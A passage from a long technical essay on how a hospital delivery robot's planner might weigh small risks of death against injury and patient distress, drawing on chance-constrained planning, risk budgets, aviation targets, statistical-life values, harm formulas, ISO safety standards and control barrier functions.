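| 1% | 0.990% | 637.81 m | 725.2 |
| 0.1% | 0.016% | 644.82 m | 801.0 |
| 0.01% | 0.0094% | 645.54 m | 910.5 |

With the 1 percent cap, the planner penalizes a crash no more than a safe landing followed by a 725-metre drive. Nobody running a Mars mission would openly choose that penalty. Tightening the cap to 0.01 percent removes 99 percent of the risk and adds less than eight metres to the drive. A designer who looks only at the cap could miss this, so it makes sense to calculate the crash penalty a cap implies before choosing it.

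### Random choices and starting points

With the 0.1 percent cap, the Mars planner used less than a fifth of the allowed risk. The best landing site jumps from one scientific target to another as λ rises, and no value of λ gives a risk of exactly 0.1 percent. The planner could have shortened the average drive by choosing between the two sites at random.

The same thing can happen in a hospital. Suppose a robot has a careful plan with a death probability of 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ and a graded cost of 4, and a quick plan with a death probability of 2 × 10⁻⁸ and a graded cost of 1. The cap is 10⁻⁸. If the robot takes the quick plan with probability q, its overall risk is

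(1 − q) × 0.5 × 10⁻⁸ + q × 2 × 10⁻⁸

This equals the cap when q is one third. The best policy under the cap therefore takes the quick plan a third of the time and has an average graded cost of 3, compared with 4 for always taking the careful plan. However, the one patient in three who gets the quick plan faces twice the risk that the cap was meant to allow.

Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, proves more generally that when a problem limits the probability of failure, the best policy can be a random choice among deterministic ones. Otsubo applies the method to a mobile robot avoiding obstacles, and prefers capping the probability of failure to minimizing it because minimizing it can make a robot too cautious.

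Each patient's risk is exactly 10⁻⁸ before the robot chooses, which could be a defence of choosing at random. But once the robot has chosen the quick plan, it carries out a plan that the cap would forbid on its own. Shakerinava and colleagues attribute such behaviour to constrained MDPs violating the independence axiom as well as continuity. Independence fails here because mixing some of the quick plan into the careful plan improves the result, even though the quick plan is unacceptable on its own.

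In the corridor, a robot allowed to choose at random would pass fast in 18 percent of encounters and slowly in the rest. The implied penalty for a death is then about 16.6 million points, equal to that for 1,660 injuries. A designer can prevent this by applying the cap to the plan the robot actually carries out. The robot then always passes slowly and leaves most of the permitted risk unused.

A cap on average risk can also make the best policy depend on where the robot tends to start. Suppose half of its trips begin in an empty lobby, where the risk is almost zero, and half in a corridor with the careful and quick plans. The robot can then always take the quick plan in the corridor, because the average risk over all trips is 10⁻⁸, which meets the cap. If every trip began in the corridor, it could take the quick plan only a third of the time. The lobby trips therefore allow the robot to expose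 patients in the corridor to more risk. A separate cap for each starting point solves this, but does not limit the total risk over many trips.

### Emergencies

Suppose a patient trips and falls towards the robot, and every available plan has a death probability of at least one in a million, so none meets the cap of 10⁻⁸. Ono and colleagues' algorithm first calculates the lowest achievable risk. If that exceeds the cap, the algorithm reports that the problem is infeasible and returns no policy. The cap does not rank the plans that exceed it, so it provides no basis for choosing a risk of one in a million over a risk of one in ten.

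The designer therefore has to add a fallback, usually a ranking or a penalty. Wongpiromsarn's method ranks plans by how far they exceed the threshold. The controller in Lesser and Abate's *Multi-Objective Optimal Control with Safety as a Priority* finds the highest achievable probability of safety, keeps every policy within a set tolerance of it, and chooses the one with the lowest cost. Because the cap isn't fixed in advance, some policy always qualifies, but if the lowest achievable risk is high, the permitted risk is high too. *HMPCC* (2025), a controller for teams of robots that work around people, limits the probability of coming too close to someone and adds a slack variable that relaxes the limit as predictions become less certain.

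The fallback may matter more than the cap. If one encounter in 10,000 is an emergency with a 1 in 1,000 probability of death, emergencies add an average risk of 10⁻⁷ per encounter. This is ten times the cap, so most deaths would happen while the robot is following the fallback.

### Small risks over many encounters

A hospital chain with 1,000 robots, each meeting 1,000 patients a day, has 365 million encounters a year. With a cap of 10⁻⁸ per encounter, the permitted number of deaths is

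10⁻⁸ × 1,000 × 1,000 × 365 = 3.65 a year

If the robots used all of the permitted risk and the deaths were independent, the probability of at least one death in a year would be 97 percent. The actual number of deaths depends on the robots' plans. If every encounter were like the one in the corridor, passing slowly would cause about 0.40 deaths a year and waiting would cause about 0.37.

The obvious remedy is to cap the total risk and divide it up. Engineers call this division risk allocation. Kuwata, Pavone and Balaram take this approach for a proposed Mars rover in *A Risk-Constrained Multi-Stage Decision Making Approach*, with a single limit on the probability of mission failure that covers both landing and driving. The total stays within its limit if the individual caps add up to no more than that limit, by the inequality that Ono and colleagues use.

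Meng and colleagues divide their 10 percent between two sources of error:

Δₒ + z × Δₑ ≤ Δ

Here Δₒ is the risk from not knowing where the worker's arms are, Δₑ is the probability in each planning cycle that the robot is not where its model predicts, and z is the number of cycles. In a ten-second task with 60 cycles and a Δₑ of 0.001, model errors account for 6 of the 10 percentage points allowed. The formula counts Δₒ only once, although the robot could hit the worker's arms at a different place in each cycle. It therefore does not show that the total stays within 10 percent unless the risk of hitting the arms is limited over the whole movement.

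Equal shares are simple but wasteful, because a little extra risk may prevent a lot of distress in one encounter and almost none in another. A fleet that minimises its total graded cost under a total budget B solves

minimise G₁ + G₂ + … subject to p₁ + p₂ + … ≤ B

A Lagrange multiplier λ separates this into one problem per encounter, in which the robot minimises G + λ × p, with the same λ everywhere. Apart from cases where it has to break ties or choose at random, a fleet that uses its risk budget optimally therefore behaves as if it gave a death the same weight in every encounter. The designer sets the number of deaths allowed, which determines that weight.

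A budget can also be impossible to meet. If every encounter were like the one in the corridor, even always waiting would cause about one death every three years, so the robots could not meet a limit of one in ten years. The hospital would have to use softer robots, widen its corridors or send the robots out less often. Each additional robot would reduce the others' share of the budget, so a patient's protection would depend on the size of the fleet.

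### Aviation's probability targets

Aircraft regulators have used probability limits for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance on aircraft systems, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets a different limit for each level of harm:

| Failure condition | Effect on people other than the flight crew | Average probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | about 10⁻³ or less |
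| Major | Physical distress, possibly injuries | about 10⁻⁵ or less |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injury to a small number | about 10⁻⁷ or less |
| Catastrophic | Multiple fatalities | about 10⁻⁹ or less |

The figure for catastrophic failures dates from the 1960s, when British regulators working on Concorde put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. This gave a total of 10⁻⁷ per hour for catastrophic system failures. Checking the total directly was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour.

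Killing one patient would count as "hazardous", because the FAA defines multiple fatalities as two or more. At 1,000 encounters a day, or about 42 an hour, a cap of 10⁻⁸ per encounter allows a death probability of about 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, four times the hazardous limit. Passing slowly every time would give about 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which is within the limit. The comparison is rough because the aviation limits apply to each failure condition separately, while the corridor figures cover everything that could kill the patient.

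The FAA warns that data on component failures are often imprecise, and that a calculated probability of 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience suggests the failure can happen. It also requires that no single failure cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions such as failures too physically implausible to expect. An aircraft maker therefore cannot justify a design in which one broken part would bring down the plane just by calculating that the part will almost never break.

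## Pricing death, injury and distress on one scale

A fleet that uses its risk budget optimally gives a death the same weight in every encounter. A designer can also choose that weight first, which then determines the number of deaths. The robot then minimises G + V × p, where V is the weight given to a death.

The best argument for giving death a finite weight is that people already trade a risk of death for lesser goods whenever they choose a speed or a route. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, point out that setting an urban speed limit implicitly weighs risk against traffic flow. A car that accepted no risk of collision would never move, which roboticists call the freezing robot problem.

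Stating an exchange rate between deaths and distress makes these trades consistent. Suppose a hospital's robots cause a billion points of distress for each death they prevent in one ward, but pass up chances in another ward to prevent a death by causing only ten million points. If the hospital relaxes precautions in the first ward enough to allow one more death, it avoids a billion points of distress and can prevent up to 100 deaths in the second ward without increasing the total. Such improvements are possible until both wards use the same rate, so even someone who cares far more about deaths than about distress has a reason to want a single rate.

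### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $142 to reduce their risk of dying this year by one in 100,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million and could expect one fewer death among them, so the value of a statistical life is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation currently uses this figure, given in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), and updates it for inflation and rising incomes. The figure for 2012 was $9.1 million.

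The $14.2 million figure describes what people give up to avoid small risks of death. It may not hold for large risks, and nobody would agree to be killed for that amount. Economists infer it from behaviour, such as the extra pay that workers require for dangerous jobs. The US Department of Transportation's *Revised Departmental Guidance 2016* (2016) likewise lists job choices and consumer purchases among the private decisions that safety influences.

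Injuries have official prices too. The Abbreviated Injury Scale grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (unsurvivable). A broken shin is usually grade 2, and a completely severed spinal cord is usually grade 5. FMCSA's *Crash Cost Methodology 2025* (2025), from the US regulator of trucks and buses, values each grade as a fraction of a statistical life. Multiplying the fractions by $14.2 million gives the prices below.

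| Grade | Severity | Fraction of a death | Price | Injuries that outweigh one death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minor | 0.003 | $42,600 | 334 |
| 2 | Moderate | 0.047 | $667,400 | 22 |
| 3 | Serious | 0.105 | $1,491,000 | 10 |
| 4 | Severe | 0.266 | $3,777,200 | 4 |
| 5 | Critical | 0.593 | $8,420,600 | 2 |
| 6 | Unsurvivable | 1 | $14,200,000 | equal to a death |

These prices cover the loss of health and life, and FMCSA adds medical bills and lost wages separately. The US Department of Transportation (2011) already used the same six fractions, citing a 2010 study of the years of healthy life lost to injuries.

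The US Department of Transportation uses official ratios to combine deaths and serious injuries into one figure when it compares road-safety projects for funding. Its *SS4A FY26 IG Project Area Crash Data* (2026) describes a programme that favours projects in places where this figure is high per million dollars requested.

### The corridor in dollars

In the corridor, the robot passes slowly only if the penalty for a death is above about 16.6 million points. If a point is worth one dollar, the official price of $14.2 million is below that threshold, so the robot passes fast.

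That verdict could easily change with different prices. The corridor example prices an injury at 10,000 points, less than a quarter of the official price of even a minor injury. The table shows the effect of correcting the injury price or, alternatively, doubling the price of a death.

| Price of a death | Price of an injury | WAIT | PASS SLOWLY | PASS FAST | The robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
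| $14.2 million | $10,000 | $10.03 | $1.03 | $0.91 | PASS FAST |
| $28.4 million | $10,000 | $10.05 | $1.04 | $1.62 | PASS SLOWLY |
| $14.2 million | $42,600 | $10.10 | $1.06 | $1.56 | PASS SLOWLY |

According to PolicyRisk's *Kids' Lives No Longer Double-Worth*, the US Consumer Product Safety Commission adopted guidance in 2024 that valued children's lives at twice the adult rate, then returned to a single value in February 2026. A robot that used the corridor's original injury price for adults and doubled it for children would slow down for children but rush past adults.

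None of these prices makes the robot wait. Compared with passing slowly, waiting reduces the risk of death by one in ten billion, which is worth about a seventh of a cent, but adds a one-in-a-million risk of injury, which costs about four cents at the official price for a minor injury. The robot would pass slowly rather than wait even if distress were priced at zero.

### From a collision to its expected harm

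The corridor table simply states each plan's probability of injury, but a real planner has to estimate it. Many planners multiply the probability of a collision by its severity:

risk = p × H

Geisslinger and colleagues calculate H, the harm to person or vehicle A from a collision with B, in two steps:

Δv = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

H = 1 / (1 + e^(c₀ − c₁ × Δv − c_area))

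Here m and v are the masses and speeds, and α is the angle between the two directions of travel. The square root is the speed at which A and B approach each other, and the fraction in front makes Δv larger for the lighter party. If a 60 kg robot moving at 3.1 metres per second hits a standing person, the person's Δv is 1.3 metres per second for an 81.5 kg adult and 2.5 metres per second for a 15 kg child.

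The second formula turns Δv into a number between 0 and 1. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted its coefficients to US crash records, with separate versions for people inside vehicles and for pedestrians and cyclists. The term c_area depends on where the impact occurs. H approximates the probability of an injury of grade 3 or higher, so a broken thigh and a death both count as 1. They deliberately grouped these outcomes because they did not want to decide in general whether death or a lifelong disabling injury is worse. A robot therefore cannot use H to trade one against the other.

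Crash records for cars provide little information about small robots. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a mobility robot into dummies. The robot weighed 133 kg with a rider on board.

| Speed of impact | Serious chest injury, child | Broken shin, adult |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | no significant risk | 7.7% |
| 1.5 m/s | no significant risk | 14.9% |
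| 3.1 m/s | 50.8% | 33.2% |

Without the rider, the robot weighed 60 kg, and the risk to the child's chest at the highest speed fell to 32.4 percent. But in simulated head impacts, mass made little difference once the robot weighed more than 20 kg. Covering the robot in rubber reduced the peak acceleration of the head by up to 82 percent.

A designer can put such figures straight into the price formula. If a plan has a one-in-a-million probability of hitting a child's chest at 3.1 metres per second, the expected cost of a serious injury is

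10⁻⁶ × 0.508 × $1,491,000 ≈ $0.76

At 1.5 metres per second, this cost is close to zero, which is a strong reason to slow down. But slower collisions did not make the dummies' falls any gentler. When the dummies fell over, the child's head hit the ground hard enough to make a serious injury likely in 7 of 14 trials, and the adult's did in 1 of 3. Paez-Granados and Billard could not estimate how often a real person would fall. For a frail patient, that may be the most important number, and any formula based only on impact speed leaves it out.

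The part of the body also matters. According to *Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2026), a robot arm can safely move more than ten times as fast if it only has to allow for bumping a less sensitive region, such as someone's arm or torso, than if it has to allow for trapping their face.

These calculations are now fast enough for planners to use while driving. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (2026) computes the expected severity of a collision when another vehicle's position, heading and speed are all uncertain, and can assign different severities to different kinds of impact.

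### A planner that shares out risk

In a 2023 paper in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Geisslinger and colleagues built their harm formula into a planner for self-driving cars. The planner generates many trajectories and sorts them into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above a maximum acceptable risk, and valid. It then chooses from the best level that contains any trajectories.

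If there are valid trajectories, which must stay under a risk cap, the car chooses the one that minimises a weighted sum of risk, travel time and passenger discomfort. If there are none, the car treats the situation as an emergency and minimises risk alone.

The risk term is itself a weighted sum of four parts:

- the average risk over all road users
- the average difference in risk between pairs of road users
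- the greatest harm that anyone could suffer, whatever its probability
- a discount for risk to people who are responsible for it, for example because they break traffic rules

The second part can outweigh the first. Suppose one trajectory gives the car a risk of 0.01 and a cyclist a risk of 0.05, while another gives both 0.035. The first trajectory has the lower average risk, 0.03 against 0.035, but the difference between the two risks is 0.04 for the first trajectory and 0 for the second. With equal weights and everything else the same, the first trajectory scores 0.07 and the second 0.035, so the car takes the second, which has more total risk but shares it equally. A cost function that penalized only death would never choose the second trajectory for that reason.

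Like an infinite penalty, the third part ignores how unlikely the harm is, even when a car passes a cyclist at a generous distance and has only a tiny chance of a fatal collision. An exponent in the formula can reduce this part's influence, but Geisslinger and colleagues leave the exponent, the weights and the maximum acceptable risk for society to decide.

They compared the ethical planner with a selfish one, which counted only the risk to the car, and a standard one, which ignored risk. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, the car faced about the same risk with the ethical planner as with the selfish one, while the highest risks to other road users were considerably lower, especially for pedestrians and cyclists. In the simulated collisions, the two planners caused pedestrians and cyclists about the same total harm, although there were too few accidents for a reliable comparison. The simulated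 traffic did not react to the car, so the tests left out the discount for responsibility. TUM (2023), the university where they developed the planner, announced that tests on a research vehicle would follow.

Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, object that this planner estimates risk only from the car's own point of view. If the automated car is in another driver's blind spot, it may underestimate the risk to that driver because it detects them clearly. Across 683 simulated scenarios, they compared a planner that minimised only the car's risk with one that balanced it against the risk from other road users' perspectives. The balanced planner raised the car's risk by 7.5 to 8.7 percent and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4 to 22.3 percent. A purely altruistic planner did worse, because it exposed the car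 to much more risk without consistently helping anyone else. However, Tolksdorf and colleagues had to set by hand how well the other road users could predict the car.

*Learning to Drive Ethically* (Li and Okhrin, 2025) reused the harm formula to train a car by trial and error on recorded Waymo traffic. The training limited the car's total expected cost, which combined average risk, inequality and worst-case harm. On 75 new scenarios, with the tightest limit, the car's average risk score for other road users was 0.071, compared with 0.398 for a car trained without that cost. A version that counted only its own risk scored 0.099. The spread between scenarios was about as large as the scores themselves, so the difference between 0.071 and 0.099 is weak evidence that considering other people helped.

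The limit matters here because the penalties in the reward are surprisingly low. The car earns 25 points for arriving and loses 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist, which also ends the trip and forfeits the 25. An additional 1 percent chance of hitting someone therefore lowers its expected reward by only 0.4 points, which it can make up by driving a little faster. Training rewards often contain trade-offs like this, though few people would defend them in public.

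### Trading a little probability for a large saving

A linear price on distress has no upper limit, so enough distress in a single run can outweigh a death. Freire and Delgado (2017) propose a criterion, GUBS (Goals with Utility-Based Semantics), that avoids this but still lets the robot accept small risks.

Freire and Delgado give the example of a person who wants to cross a river above a waterfall. A bridge 10,000 metres upstream is completely safe. Swimming across is risky, but the risk shrinks the further upstream the person starts. A planner that puts the probability of success strictly first always sends the person to the bridge, even if swimming from a much nearer point would be almost as safe. Freire and Delgado think that a small increase in the risk of failure should be acceptable if it saves enough walking.

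Each run has the utility

U = u(C) + K if the robot reaches the goal

U = u(C) if it does not

where C is the total cost of the run. The function u falls as C rises but always stays between two limits, u_min and u_max. If K is greater than u_max − u_min, every successful run is better than every failed one, however much the successful run costs. The robot then maximises the average of U, so it can still give up some probability of success.

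Freire and Delgado also prove how much it can give up. Let P be the higher probability of success and P′ the lower one. The robot can prefer the riskier policy only if

P′/P > K / (u_max − u_min + K)

Suppose one policy succeeds with probability 0.90 at a cost of 1,000, and another succeeds with probability 0.89 at a cost of 1. If u ranges from 0 to 1, any K above 89 makes the robot choose the first policy, whatever the costs are. With a smaller K, it may choose the second. A designer can therefore use K to limit the relative loss of success the robot will ever accept, without knowing the costs in advance. An ordinary penalty can't set such a limit without that knowledge.

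For the corridor, suppose the goal is that nobody dies and u(C) = e^(−C/100,000), which falls from 1 towards 0 as C grows. Any K above 1 makes every run without a death better than every run with one. But the robot still passes fast if K is below about 170, passes slowly from there up to about 900,000, and waits only above that. With K = 2, it would let a patient suffer any amount of distress to prevent a certain death, but it would still pass fast to avoid one point of distress. These preferences are coherent, and perhaps close to how most people live.

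The upper limit on distress creates its own problem. Once a run has accumulated a high cost, u is almost flat and further distress hardly counts. *An Exact Algorithm to Make a Trade-Off between Cost and Probability* (Freire, Delgado and Reis, 2019) proves that, with an exponential u like this one, the best policy depends on the cost so far and, once that cost passes a certain level, puts the probability of success strictly first. If a run covers a whole shift, a robot that has already frightened many patients would become more careful about killing the next one and less careful about frightening them. It is hard to see why a patient's treatment should depend on what happened earlier in the shift. Starting a new run for each encounter avoids this, but then distress has no upper limit across encounters.

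### What a fright is worth

So far, the designer has made up the points assigned to distress. Researchers measure distress mostly by asking people. For *Empirical Prediction of Pedestrian Comfort in Mobile Robot–Pedestrian Encounters*, Jafari, Nguyen and Liu (2026) had 32 volunteers walk towards a robot in a hallway and rate each encounter from 1, the most dangerous, to 5, the most comfortable. The volunteers believed the robot was driving itself, but an operator was steering it. The average rating was 4.04 when the robot moved at 1.4 metres per second and 3.56 at twice that speed.

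Comfort also dropped sharply when the robot came within about half a metre. It was most strongly linked to the shortest time to collision, meaning how soon the robot and the person would have collided if neither had changed course. But all of these relationships were moderate at best. When the researchers combined six measures of the robot's movement into one predictor, the odds that a person felt comfortable were 3.67 times as high when it predicted comfort as when it didn't. That is useful for choosing between paths, and Jafari and colleagues suggest adding such predictions to planners' cost functions. The predictor is still a rough guide to how any one person feels, and the volunteers were aged 23 to 41, so the results may not carry over to frail patients.

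Distress depends on more than a robot's distance and speed. In *Look Further* (2026), ten people met a delivery robot in a corridor. Some were anxious when it kept to one side the whole way, because they could not tell whether it would suddenly change position. They preferred a robot that visibly moved aside, but they found six metres uncomfortably close for this manoeuvre, and some found ten metres confusing. The team chose eight. A planner that counts only closeness would miss the distress of not knowing what the robot will do.

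Heart rate and skin conductance rise with distress, but also with effort and excitement. If a robot's designers used these signals to measure distress without asking the patient, they could mistake the effort of struggling along a corridor for distress.

Even a perfect measure of distress would not put a price on it. A rating of 2 is worse than a rating of 4, but not necessarily twice as bad, and two people may not mean the same thing by a 2. Jafari and colleagues chose their statistics partly for this reason. The official injury scale doesn't help either, because it values "no injury" at zero and so assigns no cost to terrifying a patient without touching them.

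With the official prices for a death and a minor injury, the robot in the corridor passes fast if a point of distress is worth more than about $1.50, and slowly if it is worth less. No one has yet measured this value, so designers have to guess it, though economists could estimate it by asking patients what they would pay to avoid a fright.

### The boundary between death and grave injury

A strict ranking with death alone at the top puts any reduction in the risk of death ahead of any reduction in the risk of injury, however grave. Suppose one plan carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of paralysing the patient, and another carries no such risk but adds one death in ten billion encounters. A robot using this ranking chooses the first plan, which paralyses ten million people for each death it prevents. This is very hard to accept, especially since many people regard some injuries as nearly as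 bad as death.

Moving paralysis up to the top level only shifts the problem down one grade. If grade 5 injuries share the top level with death and grade 4 injuries do not, any reduction in grade 5 injuries outweighs any number of grade 4 injuries, although the official prices of the two grades differ by a factor of only 2.2. The factor is about 16 between grades 1 and 2, and below 3 between every other pair of neighbouring grades. Wherever the designer separates the levels, the cost function replaces a fairly small price ratio with an infinite one.

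Pricing avoids such jumps, but it has the unwelcome consequence that enough frights are as bad as a death. If a fright is worth $1.42, ten million of them are enough. Anyone who disagrees has to say which finite exchange rate they reject, because if 334 minor injuries outweigh a death, and some number of frights outweighs a minor injury, then enough frights outweigh a death.

The most plausible place for a break is between distress and physical injury, where the official scale also has one. But then preventing a single bruise would justify any amount of terror. A defender of ranking could reply that a boundary may exist even if nobody can say exactly where it is, just as no exact number of hairs separates bald people from the rest. That is a fair philosophical reply, but a robot's cost function has to specify an exact boundary.

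Defenders of pricing can also make a better argument than pointing to the totals, because in the corridor the patient who faces the risk is the one who avoids the distress. At official prices, passing fast instead of slowly costs that patient about 69 cents in added risk of death and 81 cents in added risk of injury, and spares them one point of distress. If each patient would willingly accept that exchange, the one who is harmed was unlucky in a reasonable bargain, not sacrificed for the comfort of ten million others.

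This defence fails when some people receive the benefits and others bear the risks. If the robot hurries because the hospital wants faster deliveries, the patient bears a risk for someone else's benefit. A designer who uses prices would therefore do well to count only benefits to the people at risk, or to give other benefits a lower weight. The case for a common scale seems strong for death and the gravest injuries, but for death and distress it depends on whether the people at risk would accept the trade.

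### What people accept

Surveys offer only indirect evidence on whether people would accept a slightly higher risk of death in return for fewer frights. Geisslinger and colleagues cite a virtual driving study by Faulhaber and others to support their claim that most road users prefer to minimise overall risk. They also cite Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, who found that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that put their protection above everything else. Li and Okhrin mention the Moral Machine experiment, an online survey in which preferences about whom a car should spare differed widely between cultures. All of these findings concern who should bear the danger of a crash.

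People's actions are more informative. They take dangerous jobs for extra pay and drive to places they could have walked to. But people may hold machines to a stricter standard. Geisslinger and colleagues expect the public to accept self-driving cars only if they are significantly safer than human drivers.

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving published 20 rules in 2017. They put human life above animals and property, as a strict ranking would. When an accident is unavoidable, they forbid choosing between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition, and offsetting victims against one another. They allow general programming that reduces the number of people hurt. Geisslinger and colleagues read the rules as support for balancing risks, but the rules set no exchange rate between deaths and injuries.

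To follow such requirements, Geisslinger and colleagues left age and sex out of their harm formula. In a hospital, this would make the robot less safe, because it would pass an old patient as fast as a young one. Paez-Granados and Billard report that the risk of a fracture is 1.68 times as high for men over 70 and 1.89 times as high for women over 70. The German rule does not require the robot to ignore this difference, because slowing down for a frail person is not a choice between victims.

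## Keeping the prohibition outside the cost function

Many robot engineers would not rely on any cost function to keep people alive, however carefully its designer had chosen the penalties. A planner's cost function combines estimates, learned predictions and weights tuned for punctual deliveries, and it can change with every software update. Massiani and colleagues found that changing the reward for an ordinary task can make an existing penalty too small. A separate controller that holds the robot to a low speed near people works the same way whatever the rewards are. The designer can then let the planner weigh distress against delay, because the separate controller can override any of the planner's commands.

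### From hazards to failure rates

Manufacturers follow a procedure set out in ISO 12100, the basic machine-safety standard of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which is revising the 2010 edition. The draft that ISO (2025) circulated in October 2025 defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health", and risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm. A later draft, DIN's *ISO/DIS 12100* (2026), was open for public comment until September 2026. The procedure has four steps:

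1. List the hazards in every phase of the machine's life, including repair and foreseeable misuse.
2. Estimate how severe the harm from each hazard could be and how probable it is, given how often people are exposed and whether they could avoid it.
3. Reduce the risks, first by changing the design, then by adding guards and protective devices, and finally by warning users.
4. Repeat until the remaining risk is tolerable "based on the current values of society".

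Design changes come first because, as ISO (2003) put it in an earlier edition, "even well-designed safeguarding may fail or be violated". A software safety layer is a form of safeguarding, so by this reasoning it ranks second to making the robot too light and soft to hurt anyone.

The second step immediately raises the problem of small risks of death. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Safety of Machinery* (2024), which reproduces ISO's practical guide to the procedure, notes that it is "almost always possible that death will be the severity of harm", since even a cut can turn septic. If a team rated every hazard by its worst outcome, nearly all hazards would count as lethal. The guide suggests estimating the risk for several severities and using the highest. But to decide whether a likely cut is a higher risk than a very unlikely death, the team needs some exchange rate between severity and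 probability. Under the guide, different teams are not expected to reach the same detailed results.

If a safeguard depends on electronics, another standard, ISO 13849-1, limits how often it may fail. The limit depends on the severity of the injury, how often people are exposed and whether they can avoid it, which are among the risk parameters that the sensor maker Leuze lists. For injuries that are irreversible or fatal, the required performance levels are:

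| People are exposed | They can avoid the injury | Performance level | Dangerous failures per hour, below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rarely | Yes | c | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Rarely | Hardly | d | 10⁻⁶ |
| Often | Yes | d | 10⁻⁶ |
| Often | Hardly | e | 10⁻⁷ |

A dangerous failure is one that leaves the safety function unable to work when someone needs it. Healthy visitors can usually step out of a delivery robot's way, so the required level is d. Frail patients often can't, which raises it to level e, where the limit on dangerous failures is ten times as strict. If a hospital chain has 1,000 robots running day and night, level d allows up to about nine dangerous failures a year in each safety function, and level e about one. Most of these failures would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to be in the robot's way at the time. The table doesn't distinguish between losing a hand and dying,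 so both require the same reliability.

### How hard a robot may touch someone

The standard for industrial robots, ISO 10218, has much more to say about safety functions since its 2025 revision. According to Servo Dynamics' *Safer, Clearer, and More Explicit*, it now requires more than twenty of them, compared with only a few in the 2011 edition. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* lists another change: the revision takes in the content of ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that work alongside people. This specification limits how hard a robot may press on or strike each part of the body. Pressure limits are particularly important for sharp edges and force limits for broad surfaces, as IBF Solutions, a machine-safety consultancy, explains. Some of the limits in the 2016 specification are:

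| Part of the body | Force when pressing or trapping | Pressure when pressing or trapping | Force in a brief impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face | 65 N | 110 N/cm² | none given |
| Chest | 140 N | 120 N/cm² | 280 N |
| Shin | 130 N | 220 N/cm² | 260 N |

A force of 140 newtons is about the weight of 14 kilograms. The pressure limits are based on pain. Researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt, and the specification uses the 75th percentile of the results. Most people would therefore feel some pain at the limit, but they would be far from serious injury.

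To convert a force limit into a speed limit, the specification treats the body as a spring that absorbs the energy of the impact:

v = F / √(k × μ), with 1/μ = 1/m_body + 1/m_robot

Here k is the stiffness of the body part, and m_body is the mass that moves with it. For the chest, these are 25,000 newtons per metre and 40 kg. A machine weighing 60 kg has a μ of 24 kg, and may strike a chest at up to

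280 / √(25,000 × 24) ≈ 0.36 metres per second

This speed is about a third of the lowest speed at which Paez-Granados and Billard drove their robot into dummies. A robot that stays below it is very unlikely to kill anyone by the impact itself, but the formula, like any other based only on the impact, does not account for falls.

In any case, the standard does not cover the corridor, because the first part of ISO 10218 excludes healthcare robots and service robots in places open to the public (ISO, 2025). ISO 13482 is a closer fit, since its current edition covers personal care robots, including mobile servants (ISO, 2014). Its successor is in the approval phase, and the final draft extends to service robots in commercial use and accounts for physical contact between robots and people.

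These standards contain little about distress. Under the definition of harm in ISO 12100, a robot that terrifies a patient without damaging their health has not harmed them. The 2010 edition does call for designers to reduce mental stress on operators, but a patient in a corridor is not an operator. BS 8611, a British guide to ethical robot design, counts stress and anxiety as harms that a designer should assess. None of these standards specifies how to weigh distress against injury, so the designer of the cost function has to decide.

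### Control barrier functions

A fixed speed limit is a crude safety layer, because it slows the robot as much at two metres from a person as at half a metre. A control barrier function tightens the limit gradually. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed the method with cars in mind. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is zero or positive wherever the robot is safe:

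safe set = all states x with h(x) ≥ 0

The planner then sends a command u_plan, and the safety layer looks for the closest command that keeps the robot in the safe set. *Safe Navigation under Uncertain Obstacle Dynamics using Control Barrier Functions* (2026) writes this as

minimise ½ ‖u − u_plan‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

where ḣ is the rate at which h changes under command u. The function α is zero when h is zero and grows with h. Well inside the safe set, h may fall quickly, but at the boundary it may not fall at all. The problem is a quadratic program, meaning that it has a squared cost and linear constraints, and a computer can solve a small one many times a second.

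Suppose a robot drives straight towards a standing patient and must stay at least half a metre away. If d is the distance in metres, the designer can use h = d − 0.5. When the robot moves forward at speed u, h falls at the same rate, so ḣ = −u. With α(h) = 1 × h, in units of one per second, the constraint becomes u ≤ h, and the solution is the smaller of u_plan and h. A planner that asks for 1.2 metres per second gets the following speeds:

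| Distance to the patient | h | Speed of the robot |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 m | 2.5 | 1.2 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 | 1.0 m/s |
| 0.7 m | 0.2 | 0.2 m/s |
| 0.5 m | 0 | 0 |

The robot never crosses the half-metre line, because h shrinks no faster than e^(−t) and so cannot fall below zero. This holds for any planner, even one with a badly chosen penalty for death, which is the method's main appeal to anyone who distrusts cost functions.

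The guarantee holds only if the robot can carry out the command. If a patient steps out of a doorway 0.6 metres ahead, the permitted speed drops at once to 0.1 metres per second, but no robot can slow down instantly. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*, note that the program may have no solution when the safety condition conflicts with the limits of the motors. For certain systems, they derive tests that show in advance where this cannot happen. A designer can also build the braking distance into h, but must still assume something about how suddenly people appear.

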